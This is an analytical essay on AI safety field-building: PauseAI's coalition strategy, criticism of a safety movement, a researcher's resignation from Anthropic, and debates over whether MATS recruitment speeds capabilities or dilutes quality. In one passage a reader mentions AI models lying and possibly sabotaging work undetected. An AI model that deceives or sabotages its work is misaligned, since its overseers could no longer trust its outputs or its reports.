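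Sherman wants safety advocates to approach anyone with a complaint about AI, including parents, workers and people who live near data centres. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress would eventually pass laws on AI, and that the groups that took part would shape them. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. McCoy and Sherman see this as a reason to join a larger coalition, since advocates are unlikely to win on that issue alone. The low ranking could also lead the coalition to drop existential risk before its other issues.

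### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expected this in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two weeks before the book came out. He doubted that complicated arguments about losing control of AI could sustain a movement, so he thought organisers would have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies. Many members would then care mainly about those issues.

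His second step was that a movement would struggle to change its demands. Movements hold together by committing to something simple, and members may see a change of course as betrayal, but useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement formed to stop AI at GPT-4's level, or to enforce a fixed limit on the computing power used for training, would have been asking for something unworkable by 2025. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count deaths on the road. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so leaders would struggle to persuade members that a new demand was better than the old one. Politicians could also satisfy a vague demand for regulation with popular laws that did little to prevent catastrophe, and populists could take over the movement.

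Da Rui and Fournes agree that a movement needs one clear demand. Theirs is an international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI, and they think a precise demand makes the movement harder to capture. National groups must follow a common charter, and the central organisation can stop them using the PauseAI name. Da Rui and Fournes say they would support a better policy if one emerged, but they don't answer Leicht's question of how they would persuade members to accept the change. A signed treaty would be a visible victory, but it might take many years, and until then the movement would have few ways to measure its progress.

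PauseAI's membership offers some evidence for the first step of Leicht's argument. A founding director of its Australian branch estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. He said the group still focuses its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. It can do this partly because experienced volunteers do much of the talking. A broad coalition would have less control over its message because its partner organisations have their own leaders and aims.

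Leicht's third step was about authenticity. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thought opposition to the ban had worked because politicians believed it was spontaneous. He argued that politicians care less about 5,000 activists than about the millions who may quietly agree with them. If wealthy donors had paid to assemble the activists, their protest would be poor evidence of what other people thought, and opponents could dismiss genuine public concern as donor-funded too. Supporters of a movement had told Leicht that votes count no matter who inspired them.

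His fear was reasonable. Eastman (2026) made this charge in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, published on a conservative website in September 2026. A hostile writer might well have made the charge regardless of how the protests began, and it matters only if politicians believe it.

Finally, Leicht worried that extreme activists would discredit the experts. He accepted research suggesting that radical groups can help more moderate groups, but only when the public can tell them apart, and he thought shared funders would make it hard to do so in AI safety. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gave Transformer a more hopeful example. Insulate Britain annoyed the public by blocking major roads, but it drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Rogers added that violence can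 damage a whole movement.

In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argued that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and pointed out that decades of climate activism had not led to much violence against oil executives. One attack can't show whether organising makes violence more or less likely, but it linked PauseAI's name to a crime. Even peaceful groups find it hard to keep their reputations separate. One reader of da Rui and Fournes's post said the public would judge PauseAI by what PauseAI US did, and vice versa, whatever disclaimers the groups wrote.

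Leicht instead proposed narrow groups that each represent one kind of person. He praised Encode, a youth organisation that had campaigned against AI-generated images of child abuse. He asked funders and training programmes to stay away from movement building, and regretted that MATS had begun to steer young people into it. He and McCoy both want people with ordinary grievances to press for AI laws, but Leicht wants them to stay in separate groups that nobody would identify with AI safety.

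### Ngo's two futures

Ngo was more concerned with how campaigning would affect the field. During the 2023 debate about a pause, he described two futures for the AI safety community and admitted that he was caricaturing both.

In the first scenario, the community knows more about the newest AI models than anyone else. Talented young researchers join because it is the best place to study and experiment with these models, and they pick up the main ideas about alignment along the way. When the public demands regulation, governments can hire from a large pool of competent people.

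In the second, the community resembles the environmental movement. It reaches more people but drives away many of the best machine-learning researchers. Some are told they are "worse than Hitler", as a friend of his was. Members think they have to be depressed to be taken seriously. They block useful safety research because it might also help AI companies, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. The regulations they win have many loopholes.

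Ngo thought that public advocacy could still be valuable and asked campaigners to look for ways to avoid the second future. He disclosed that he worked at OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. Most readers who voted on his comment seem to have disagreed with it. One of them retold his two stories with different endings, in which the expert community might make slow progress on interpretability, draw more talent into building powerful AI and fail to prevent a disaster. The activist community might win national laws and international cooperation, as environmentalists had won hundreds of billions of dollars for clean technology. Ngo answered that money does less for alignment research than for solar panels, because progress in alignment is harder to measure. He therefore thought a culture of clear thinking was too valuable to give up for better campaigning.

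Both communities have grown since then, and they overlap. In 2026, 152 professors signed a statement from PauseAI's German branch calling on their government to support limits on AI. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, asked the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Talk of slowing down evidently did not put off many technical experts, although signing a letter to a government is much less confrontational than joining a street protest.

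### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026).

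Better-known people than Coxon had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post got 6.1 million views, and when Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his got about one million in two days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) tried to explain why Coxon's warning reached more people. Coxon had unusual support from colleagues, including Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Politicians also reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

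Lichtenberg also credits the campaign against data centres. Between February and March 2026, American opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who were already angry with AI companies may have been more willing to believe a warning from inside one. Lichtenberg adds that an idea can also spread because people keep seeing it, whether or not it is true, so the number of views is weak evidence of how many people Coxon convinced.

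The figures fit both sides of the argument about a movement. McCoy and Sherman had said that everyday grievances would lead people to worry about the larger danger, and something like this may have happened. But electricity bills are the kind of concern that Leicht expected to take over, and these polls did not ask about extinction.

Far fewer people attended protests than read the post. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people nine days after Coxon's announcement. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that larger events followed.

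| Date in 2026 | Protest | People |
|---|---|---|
| February | March past AI companies' offices, London | about 300 |
| March | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | a few dozen to 200 |
| 17 September | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | about 24 |
| 21 November | PauseAI rally for a moratorium on advanced AI | about 1,000 |
| 5 December | March Against the Machines, London | hundreds |

*One year of PauseAI UK* claims that PauseAI's protests double in size every seven months and describes a hypothetical march of a million people in London. Starting from 300 people in February, that rate would give about 730 by late November, so the rally of 1,000 was larger than expected. Even so, protests growing at that rate would not reach a million people until late 2032. Two protests are very little evidence for a trend, and one reader of the post was sceptical about extrapolating from it.

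Some of the largest organisations to join in came from outside AI safety. On 20 October, Irreplaceable held a national walkout in the United States to demand a freeze on AI. Its page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 18 partners, including a nurses' union, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race. The page also quotes a warning that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans, so the coalition was still raising the risk of extinction. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that protesters also asked Congress for more thoughtful regulation, which politicians could provide in many ways.

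Forlini complained that Coxon had frightened the public without telling people what to do. PauseAI had suggestions ready but not enough staff. In June it had warned that a movement must exist before a moment like this arrives, and that its money would run out in October, though a later donation added about two months. In the week after the resignation, Fournes urged everyone who worked in AI safety to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and politicians. He said that many journalists and politicians wanted to speak about the risk but knew they lacked the technical knowledge, and that they were surprisingly willing to be briefed. For anyone who followed this advice, public attention at first took time away from research. New supporters could write to their representatives almost immediately, but most could not give the briefings.

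## Does recruiting for AI safety also speed up AI development?

Worry about AI helped create both of the companies that Coxon accused of gambling with people's lives. Elon Musk, the main donor behind the Future of Life Institute's safety grants, co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, and safety-minded staff later left it to start Anthropic. When Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field should encourage more people to start organisations, Habryka replied that its central examples of founders were the people behind Anthropic, OpenAI and "arguably" DeepMind. Someone who recruits for AI safety may therefore be training a person who will make AI more powerful or start another company to build it.

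### A recruit who went to OpenAI

Adam Scholl spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping MIRI recruit at its workshops for computer scientists. In the discussion of Kidd's post, he described the participant he had most obviously influenced. This person worked outside machine learning and at first seemed uninterested in AI safety, but decided to work on it after talking to Scholl. A few months later, the person left their job to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and has done it ever since.

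Scholl calls this "paradoxical impact", after drugs that act on the right part of the body but have the opposite of the intended effect. He thinks recruiting is risky for the same reason it is appealing. A recruiter can change somebody's whole career in a few conversations, but knows very little about what that person will do next. Scholl also wonders whether people who are quickly persuaded tend to be more confused about what would help, and whether it is currently easier to make AI riskier than safer.

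He still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm, and he could hardly imagine humanity surviving advanced AI if nobody had publicised the problem. One participant's case can't show how often recruiting backfires, and a sudden change of career is easier to notice than a gradual one.

There is better evidence that recruiting changes careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), written by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so. Asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. The figure is probably too high, because the funder ran the survey and found some of the respondents through the programmes. But if programmes deserve credit for these careers, they also share responsibility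 for recruits who go on to build more powerful AI. Bergal accepts that recruiting can do harm, for example by empowering people who make the field worse, and mentions Sam Bankman-Fried. Her best guess is that the benefits have been much larger than the harms.

### Kidd's estimate and the ratio argument

In May 2023, Kidd defended MATS against the capabilities objection by arguing that most scholars would have worked in machine learning anyway, because the typical scholar was already a graduate student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS advertised mainly to people who already cared about AI safety, and required applicants to answer difficult questions about it. It also paid much less than an internship at a technology company, which should put off people who mostly want money. By the winter of 2023 to 2024 it had cut its pay from $50 an hour to $30, partly to afford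 more scholars. These precautions affect who enters the programme, but scholars can still take very well-paid capabilities jobs afterwards.

Kidd's main reply was that a few such cases would not matter much. He estimated that one more median MATS scholar working on safety would make up for five to ten more median capabilities researchers. Most capabilities researchers, he wrote, "do pointless stuff like image generation", and safety had more easy discoveries left. He also thought it very unlikely that a round of MATS would produce even one to five capabilities researchers.

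In a 2026 discussion of field-building, a commenter illustrated the idea with invented numbers. In the example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group. The commenter considered an even split very pessimistic, but it still raises the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers. The last row of the table adds a less favourable case.

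| | Capabilities | Safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 500 average recruits to each side | 10,500 | 1,500 | 7 to 1 |
| Same, but each capabilities recruit does the work of ten | equivalent to 15,000 | 1,500 | 10 to 1 |

If recruits are average, the ratio improves as long as more than one in eleven goes into safety. This threshold depends almost entirely on the starting sizes of the two fields. If capabilities research were a hundred times as large as safety research, one safety recruit would balance a hundred capabilities recruits. Someone from MATS, apparently Kidd, wrote in the same discussion that the break-even point was probably closer to one to a hundred, though one to ten wasn't crazy.

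Both calculations treat safety work as if it offset capabilities work in proportion. That would be correct if dangerous AI arrived sooner in proportion to the number of people building it, and if only the total amount of safety work done by then mattered. Suppose 10,000 capabilities researchers would take five years to build dangerous AI. With 500 more, they would finish about three months sooner. In the original five years, 1,000 safety researchers would do 5,000 researcher-years of work, while 1,500 would do about 7,100 in the shorter time. On these assumptions, adding 500 people to each side would be very good for safety.

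It looks worse if safety researchers have to take the important steps one after another, as Soares believed. Then 500 more researchers would speed up the work only a little, and the field would have lost three months that hiring couldn't recover.

Another commenter pointed out that a safety method might make today's models reliable but fail on systems much more intelligent than people. Companies could then build and sell more powerful models sooner and still have no way to control the ones that matter most. This commenter had once believed that most alignment research backfired in this way, and still thought much of it might.

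The other assumption is that recruits are average. Kidd's point about image generation may be true of the median capabilities researcher, but probably not of someone OpenAI hires to improve its best models. In the last row of the table, 500 unusually productive capabilities recruits cancel the benefit of the 500 safety recruits.

Founders are a more extreme case. Kidd knew of only two start-ups with roots in AI safety that sold training environments to AI companies, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. Habryka expected many more start-ups selling training environments within a year or two, because the business had only just become profitable. But these counts give every organisation equal weight, and Anthropic alone employs several times as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field. Kidd thought safety start-ups rarely do a lot of harm,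 but he agreed that starting a new frontier AI company could.

How people judge the past therefore depends heavily on whether they blame AI safety for the big AI companies. One participant in the 2026 discussion thought that if AI safety is to blame, recruitment has probably done much more harm than good. Another, apparently Habryka, replied that anyone who counts the harms that broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. One benefit is that the public can now turn to people who have worried about AI for many years and have visibly tried to help. He still found it plausible that the overall effect was negative.

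A third participant doubted that the world would have used a delay well, because without the movement people would have known less about the danger. The participant also thought new recruits speed up AI much less than early ones did, now that so much other money and talent goes into it. That seems right for most recruits. In 2010 few people were trying to build general AI, so a handful of converts could make a noticeable difference, whereas a company with thousands of applicants gains much less from one more.

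### Where MATS alumni went

The commenter who made the ratio argument also cited a survey of MATS alumni as evidence that an even split was far too pessimistic. The survey covered people who finished the programme before the winter of 2023 to 2024 and responded before September 2024. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4%, apparently one person out of 72, were working or interning on capabilities.

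MATS first published a figure of 7%. Kidd explained in an erratum that this included two people who had finished too late for the survey. Two others who worked on capabilities had finished in time but did not answer until September 2024. Including them would bring the total to three people out of 74, or 4.1%. Kidd thought this would be misleading, because several other alumni had also answered late and he would be adding only those who worked on capabilities. A range of 1 to 4% is about as precise an estimate as the survey allows, and it could still be too low if people who had left safety work were less likely to reply.

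Later figures cover more people but are harder to interpret. In late 2025, when 80% of alumni were working on AI safety, Kidd estimated that about 2% were doing capabilities work at frontier companies. The 2026 comment from MATS gave a ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs to one in capabilities jobs. If 80% are in safety, about 10% are in capabilities. Both figures can be right if most of that 10% work outside frontier companies.

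Even 10% is much better than the one-in-eleven rule requires. The survey and the later figures are good evidence against the fear that MATS mostly trains people to build more powerful AI, at least if safety jobs at AI companies count as safety work.

### Safety jobs inside AI companies

Some critics don't count them that way. In the survey, alumni on the safety teams of big AI companies generally described their own work as alignment or control, so most are in the 49%. By late 2025, 27% of the alumni working on safety were at for-profit companies, or about 22% of all alumni. Scholl wrote that in Kidd's position he would be much more alarmed by the 27% than by what had happened at the MIRI workshops. He added that he knew little about MATS and was not judging the programme as a whole. Kidd thought these jobs were useful on balance, but called it a valid concern that they might mainly make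 companies look safe.

Habryka argued that the companies pressure many people to understate how difficult and dangerous the problem is. Another reader questioned whether a field short of money should train staff for some of the richest companies in the world. Companies can also choose safety research for its commercial value. One commenter reported that Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, had said the company strongly favours safety work that also makes its models more capable.

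Other readers defended the jobs. One argued that today's models lie and make careless mistakes so often that deliberate sabotage would be hard to notice, and that training them to behave better would make it stand out. This reader thought that ordinary methods, done well, could probably produce AI trustworthy enough to help align its successors. The main drawback, in the reader's view, was that companies would look more competent and less reckless than they are, and the public might miss some early warnings.

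The disagreement changes how MATS's record looks. Out of every 100 alumni, about 58 work on safety outside for-profit companies, 22 work on safety inside them, and two work on capabilities at frontier companies. Kidd would weigh the 80 people in safety against the two in capabilities. A critic who counts all the company jobs as harmful would weigh 58 against 24. By that count, MATS does harm overall only if the average person in the 24 does more than 2.4 times as much harm as the average person in the 58 does good. If 10% of alumni worked on capabilities instead of 2%, the threshold would fall to about 1.8. The threshold is probably higher, because some for-profit companies do safety research without building frontier models. Still, a critic who thinks a respected safety team helps a company to race could easily believe the harm is that large.

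Individual careers are just as hard to classify. Bergal's examples of successful recruitment include Gabriel Wu, who directed a student AI safety group at Harvard and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Critics of safety jobs at AI companies might count his career as a loss.

The field's opinion of an employer can also change after people take jobs there. Kidd pointed out that when MIRI ran its workshops, most people in AI safety had not yet turned against OpenAI. He accepted that companies now hiring MATS alumni might lose the field's trust in the same way. But he thought the field had to grow to have a chance of solving alignment in time, and that some recruits would inevitably do counterproductive work.

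### Bengio's appeal

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), which asked safety-minded employees to quit. Andrew Ng had once named him among the critics of hype about superintelligence. Bengio wrote that he had played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the possibility of his life's work doing harm, and that ChatGPT changed his mind.

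Bengio accepted that employees had real reasons to stay at AI companies, since they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thought company safety work was doing too little to slow the race and sometimes conflicted with the aim of releasing the next model. He rejected the arguments that the United States must beat China and that one company must win because only it would behave morally. He invited people to join organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He was thus recruiting for his own organisation, although he also had a long public record of warning about the risks.

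Some people had already left, including Joe Benton, who moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained that many safety researchers he knew felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He wanted outsiders to be able to see what the companies were doing because he doubted that politicians would act while the public could not see the most advanced systems.

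Three weeks after Bengio's appeal, the blogger Scott Alexander answered the wider campaign for resignations with a case for staying, *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). The initials stand for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He preferred a global pause, but thought the field also needed a plan in case the race continued. Under that plan, the companies that take alignment seriously would stay ahead of the others, then stop and use their lead for alignment research with the help of very advanced AI. They would need excellent alignment teams at that point. If the people who care most about safety have resigned, the companies may not have those teams, or may not be willing to stop.

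Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed that much of humanity's chance of survival lay in futures without a global pause. But he considered it obvious that public resignations raise the alarm, and expected that in moderation they would help even if the race went on. Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was uneasy about the fallback plan itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, he argued that it was almost the same as openly domineering calls for America to win, because in both a group that believes it is good builds dangerous AI quickly to stay ahead of people it trusts less. He had only medium confidence in this argument.

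People can also raise the alarm without quitting, as Coxon's supporters at Anthropic did, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). A resignation probably makes a warning more convincing, especially when the person gives up shares, but they can only use it once.

Much of this argument depends on how easily companies can replace people. If it's easy, the workshop participant who joined OpenAI did little to speed up AI, because somebody almost as good would have taken the job. But then a MATS graduate who joins a company's safety team also adds little, and Bengio's readers could leave without making the companies much less safe. If good people are hard to replace, all three choices matter more. Defenders of recruitment can't claim that capabilities hires are replaceable and safety hires are not unless they show that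 far fewer people can do the safety jobs.

Safety researchers who leave also need somewhere to work. McAleese counted about 90 people on the big companies' safety teams in 2025. Canada and Germany have promised LawZero more than $200 million, which would employ all 90 for about seven years at $300,000 per person per year, the top of the range Hobbhahn once proposed for new organisations. The money would run out much sooner than that, because LawZero also has to pay for computing power and the companies pay their researchers much more than $300,000.

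## Does faster growth lower the quality of the field?

Recruits who stay in safety work can still weaken the field if they have less skill, judgment or commitment than the people already in it. This is called quality dilution, and the 2022 memo against mass recruitment warned about it. In November 2025 Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that he didn't really understand the worry. Habryka, who had helped select grant recipients for the Long-Term Future Fund, tried to explain it in the comments, and the two argued about whether dilution was already happening at MATS.

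### A wide intake and strict filters

Kidd wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times as large within eight years, and he proposed filtering people later to limit dilution. If outreach attracted many weak candidates, research funders, MATS and ARENA (a technical training programme) could set high standards. If bad posts crowded out good ones, forums could moderate more strictly. As a last resort, funders could slow growth by making fewer grants.

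Kidd also doubted that growth had to lower the field's average quality. Most clever people don't work on AI safety, and until recently academics found it hard to recognise as a subject. Many possible recruits might therefore be better than the current members. Even if the average fell, he expected a larger field to do more good in total.

One reader replied by mentioning Eternal September, a phrase from Usenet, an early internet system of discussion groups. New university students used to join every September and learn the customs from older users. From 1993, commercial providers brought in newcomers all year round, faster than anyone could teach them. The reader thought any field could have this problem if it grew too fast, but didn't say how fast that was. If nobody leaves, a field growing 25% a year, Kidd's figure for working researchers, always has 20% of its members in their first year.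 Growing tenfold in eight years would raise that share to 25%, and growing a hundredfold in the same time would raise it to 44%.

The same reader pointed out that filtering takes up skilled people's time and that evaluators overlook more good candidates when they have more applications to read. Strict standards at MATS also don't keep weaker members out of the local groups where beginners start. If those groups fill up with them, promising people will have worse company to learn from and fewer will become good enough for MATS. The reader suspected that a few researchers produce most of the value, and that the best people want to join a field with a high proportion of talented colleagues, whatever its size.

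### How rejected applicants can damage a filter

Habryka thought that filters get worse as more people try to pass them. He based this on the "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car trade, which Habryka had explained that same week in his essay *Paranoia*. A lemon is a car with hidden defects. Buyers who can't recognise lemons will pay only what an average car is worth, so some owners of good cars don't sell. This lowers the average, so buyers offer even less and more good cars leave the market, until only lemons are for sale.

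Buyers can normally avoid a lemon by paying for an inspection. But in Habryka's version, the seller also owns an inspection business and has just opened another that certifies inspectors.

In AI safety, the buyers are grantmakers and programmes, which judge people by references, test results, publications and conversations. Habryka argued that people the field rejects will feel they have been cheated of resources they deserve, which gives them a reason to game whatever evaluators look at, for example by learning which opinions to express. This makes each signal less informative, even about honest applicants. At worst, he expected capable groups to try to make the field's judgment worse so that they could get in. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower their admission standards and inflate grades. He wanted the field to be especially careful with people who have built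 an identity around belonging to it, and to tell people as early as possible if it won't work out.

Kidd had not felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower MATS's standards. He said it might come later, or affect the field as a whole more than any one programme, but he did not think grade inflation had ruined universities. Another field-builder pointed out that investment banks and trading firms choose from many ambitious applicants who know the criteria, and seem to do fine. This commenter acknowledged that mistakes are harder to spot in AI safety, where it can take years to find out whether someone's work was useful, but suggested that if the field had to grow enormously, it might have to put up with some schemers.

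MATS's records contain some signs that people tried to get in dishonestly. In May, MATS (2026) analysed its selection process using applications and ratings from five rounds. The data include a label for people who cheated on a coding test, but the analysis doesn't include a count. Reviewers also seem to have marked down applications that software identified as written by AI, and MATS recommended a clearer policy on using AI in applications. Any competitive programme has to deal with such dishonesty, and it isn't evidence of organised resentment among people MATS had turned away.

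MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Mentors put 15.2% of them on their lists of preferred candidates, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants may have learned to write more convincing applications, as Habryka would expect. They may also have become better researchers, or the weakest may have given up. If they had only learned to write better applications, their advantage should have largely disappeared once mentors reviewed them. But among the candidates for empirical research whom mentors reviewed, returning applicants were still 1.8 times as likely as first-timers to make a list, down from 2.4 times among all applicants. Their improvement was therefore probably at least partly real.

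MATS's low pay may be its best defence against insincere applicants. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd described accepting a smaller salary as a "costly signal" of someone's values. But three months on a modest stipend is a small sacrifice if it leads to a job at an AI company, and Habryka listed such jobs among the best-paid and most prestigious in the world. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 said the programme had increased their skills and 30 said it had strengthened their résumés. A place that strengthens a résumé is attractive even to people who don't care about safety.

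### Why a lower acceptance rate settles nothing

Kidd cited the fall in MATS's acceptance rate from 33% to 4.3% in three years as evidence that standards had risen. Habryka replied that his own argument assumed exactly this, since more competition for places puts more pressure on the selection process.

The table below uses invented numbers to show why the rate alone isn't enough to answer the question. "Strong" applicants are those with whatever quality the field needs most. In the early round, the programme chooses at random. Later, a strong applicant is ten times as likely to get in as any other applicant, except in the third row, where gaming has reduced this to three times.

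| | Applicants | Strong applicants | Places | Acceptance rate | Strong fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early round | 100 | 60 | 33 | 33% | 20 (60%) |
| Later, few strong applicants | 2,400 | 120 | 100 | 4% | 34 (34%) |
| Later, few strong applicants and gaming | 2,400 | 120 | 100 | 4% | 14 (14%) |
| Later, many strong applicants | 2,400 | 480 | 100 | 4% | 71 (71%) |

All three later rounds have the same acceptance rate. In the second row, the average falls but the programme trains more strong people than before, which Kidd was willing to accept. In the third row, it trains fewer strong people than it did when it had a third as many places, as Habryka feared. In the last row, both the average and the total improve.

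MATS's acceptance rate also depends on who counts as an applicant. Kidd noted that the 4.3% for summer 2025 would be about 7% if he counted only people who had completed every stage. MATS reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026, a rate between 5% and 6%. Whether that is a rise or a fall depends on which 2025 figure is comparable. Someone who gets in on the third try also adds two rejections to the statistics without making the competition any stronger.

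Kidd proposed comparing MATS with SPAR, a remote, part-time programme that had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS. He would bet that the average SPAR participant had much less impact than the average MATS participant. Habryka agreed that it would be bad for MATS to accept everyone. But he was arguing that MATS's selection was getting worse, which a comparison with a less selective programme at one point in time can't test.

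### Running experiments or understanding the problem

Kidd said that mentors' ratings of fellows, fellows' scores on coding tests and their success in finding jobs had all consistently risen. But Habryka found it "very very obvious" that the typical participant had been getting worse for several rounds. By the end of the programme, he said, half of them couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, and they lost interest when he tried to discuss strategy. He accepted that they might be better machine-learning researchers than the early fellows, but thought they contributed less to the field.

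Kidd disagreed about the half, but he agreed that fellows now spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, and he was glad of the change. MATS had often tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few people had taken much interest.

Much of the disagreement was therefore about which abilities matter. Kidd distinguishes "iterators", who quickly run experiments within an existing line of research, from "connectors", who come up with new ones. MATS had become better at producing iterators, and most of its mentors wanted them. When Habryka suggested that ratings had risen because more mentors were looking only for machine-learning skill, Kidd said this was basically correct and called it "a feature, not a bug". He added that the mentors Habryka rated highly mostly seemed to want research ability too, and to think people could learn strategy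 on the job.

Habryka was suspicious of that demand because the organisations that want to hire machine-learning researchers have the most money. A programme that supplies these researchers will get applicants, good placement figures and praise from employers even if the field has a greater need for people who can decide what to work on. MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* (based on 23 interviews from late 2025) gives each side some support. Organisations strongly preferred iterators at the time, but most of the technical ones expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. Some also found three-month projects too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

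A fellow who took part in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 guessed that quality had fallen slightly. The 2023 group had included more people who impressed the fellow, but also more who were very incompetent. Some of the 2025 group had apparently never thought seriously about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it, and a significant minority had preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book. This account partly supports Habryka, but his figure of half looks too high. The fellow suggested testing applicants without internet access on basic questions, such as why an AI trained through rewards might start to seek power.

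Another participant suggested that the cause was a change in the pool of applicants rather than anyone gaming the filter. The earliest rounds of MATS drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years but had found few programmes to apply to. Once most of them had taken part, later and larger rounds had to accept people who had discovered the subject more recently. The average fellow would then know less about AI risk even if MATS selected perfectly. Faster growth uses up this backlog sooner, but newcomers can catch up. Testing the same fellows two or three years later would show whether they had.

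### Ngo's complaint about shallow projects

Ngo, who was a mentor at MATS, did not think concern about existential risk was a particularly good way to choose technical researchers. He preferred people who badly wanted to understand how intelligence works, but he didn't find many of them at MATS either. At the poster session for the latest round, a large majority of the projects looked shallow to him. He knew that nobody can finish a deep scientific project in three months, but few of the projects seemed to be heading towards one.

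In 2017 Ngo spent a three-month internship mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. It produced little besides some blog posts, but he believed it encouraged him to think more deeply afterwards. Fellows have good reason not to do the same, because a finished project does more for their careers, even if their mentor wants them to think. For his next group, Ngo chose people who seemed happy to spend the whole programme thinking. An applicant without a technical background replied that it had been incredibly difficult to find a mentor who would allow this.

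Growth could make the problem worse if applicants increase faster than jobs, because each fellow then needs more visible results to stand out. Projects could become shallower even if fellows were just as able. Habryka said he could become quite excited about a programme for ambitious research into the nature of intelligence. He also said he felt less strongly about whether people across the field were concerned about existential risk than about whether people he might hire were.

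A mentor's choice of subject can matter as much as a fellow's ability. Another critic thought MATS had replaced mentors working on the real problems of alignment with mentors working on useless but easy ones. Kidd said the critic was referring to two people, both of whom he thought did important research, and that MATS's selection committee had advised on the decision. The critic also called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered, and said most of his complaints applied to the alignment field as a whole.

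### What MATS's ratings show

Habryka asked whether Kidd had mentors' ratings over time, broken down by mentor. MATS has not published that breakdown, but its *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives the overall ratings for four rounds.

| Round | Fellows rated | Average out of 10 | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
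| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

Neither man's account fits these figures well. Only the first three rounds had finished when they argued, and the average rating had hardly changed, so it had neither consistently risen nor continuously fallen. Kidd may also have been thinking of earlier rounds. The fourth round got the best ratings, but MATS saw no clear jump in quality and described the ratings as remarkably stable.

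The ratings are also a weak test of dilution because MATS did not grow much in this period. It had 90 fellows in summer 2024 and made about 120 offers for summer 2026. Its fastest growth, from five participants to 63, came before the first of these ratings. Different mentors also judged different rounds. A mentor who cares mainly about experiments may give a high rating to someone Habryka would consider a poor recruit.

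MATS could look into this because mentors rate fellows separately on knowledge of the research area, execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The published comparison gives only the average of these four ratings for each round. Separate figures would help, but perhaps not much, because MATS found in its overview that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in the four ratings. It called this a halo effect, meaning that mentors who think well of a fellow in one respect tend to rate them highly in the others too.

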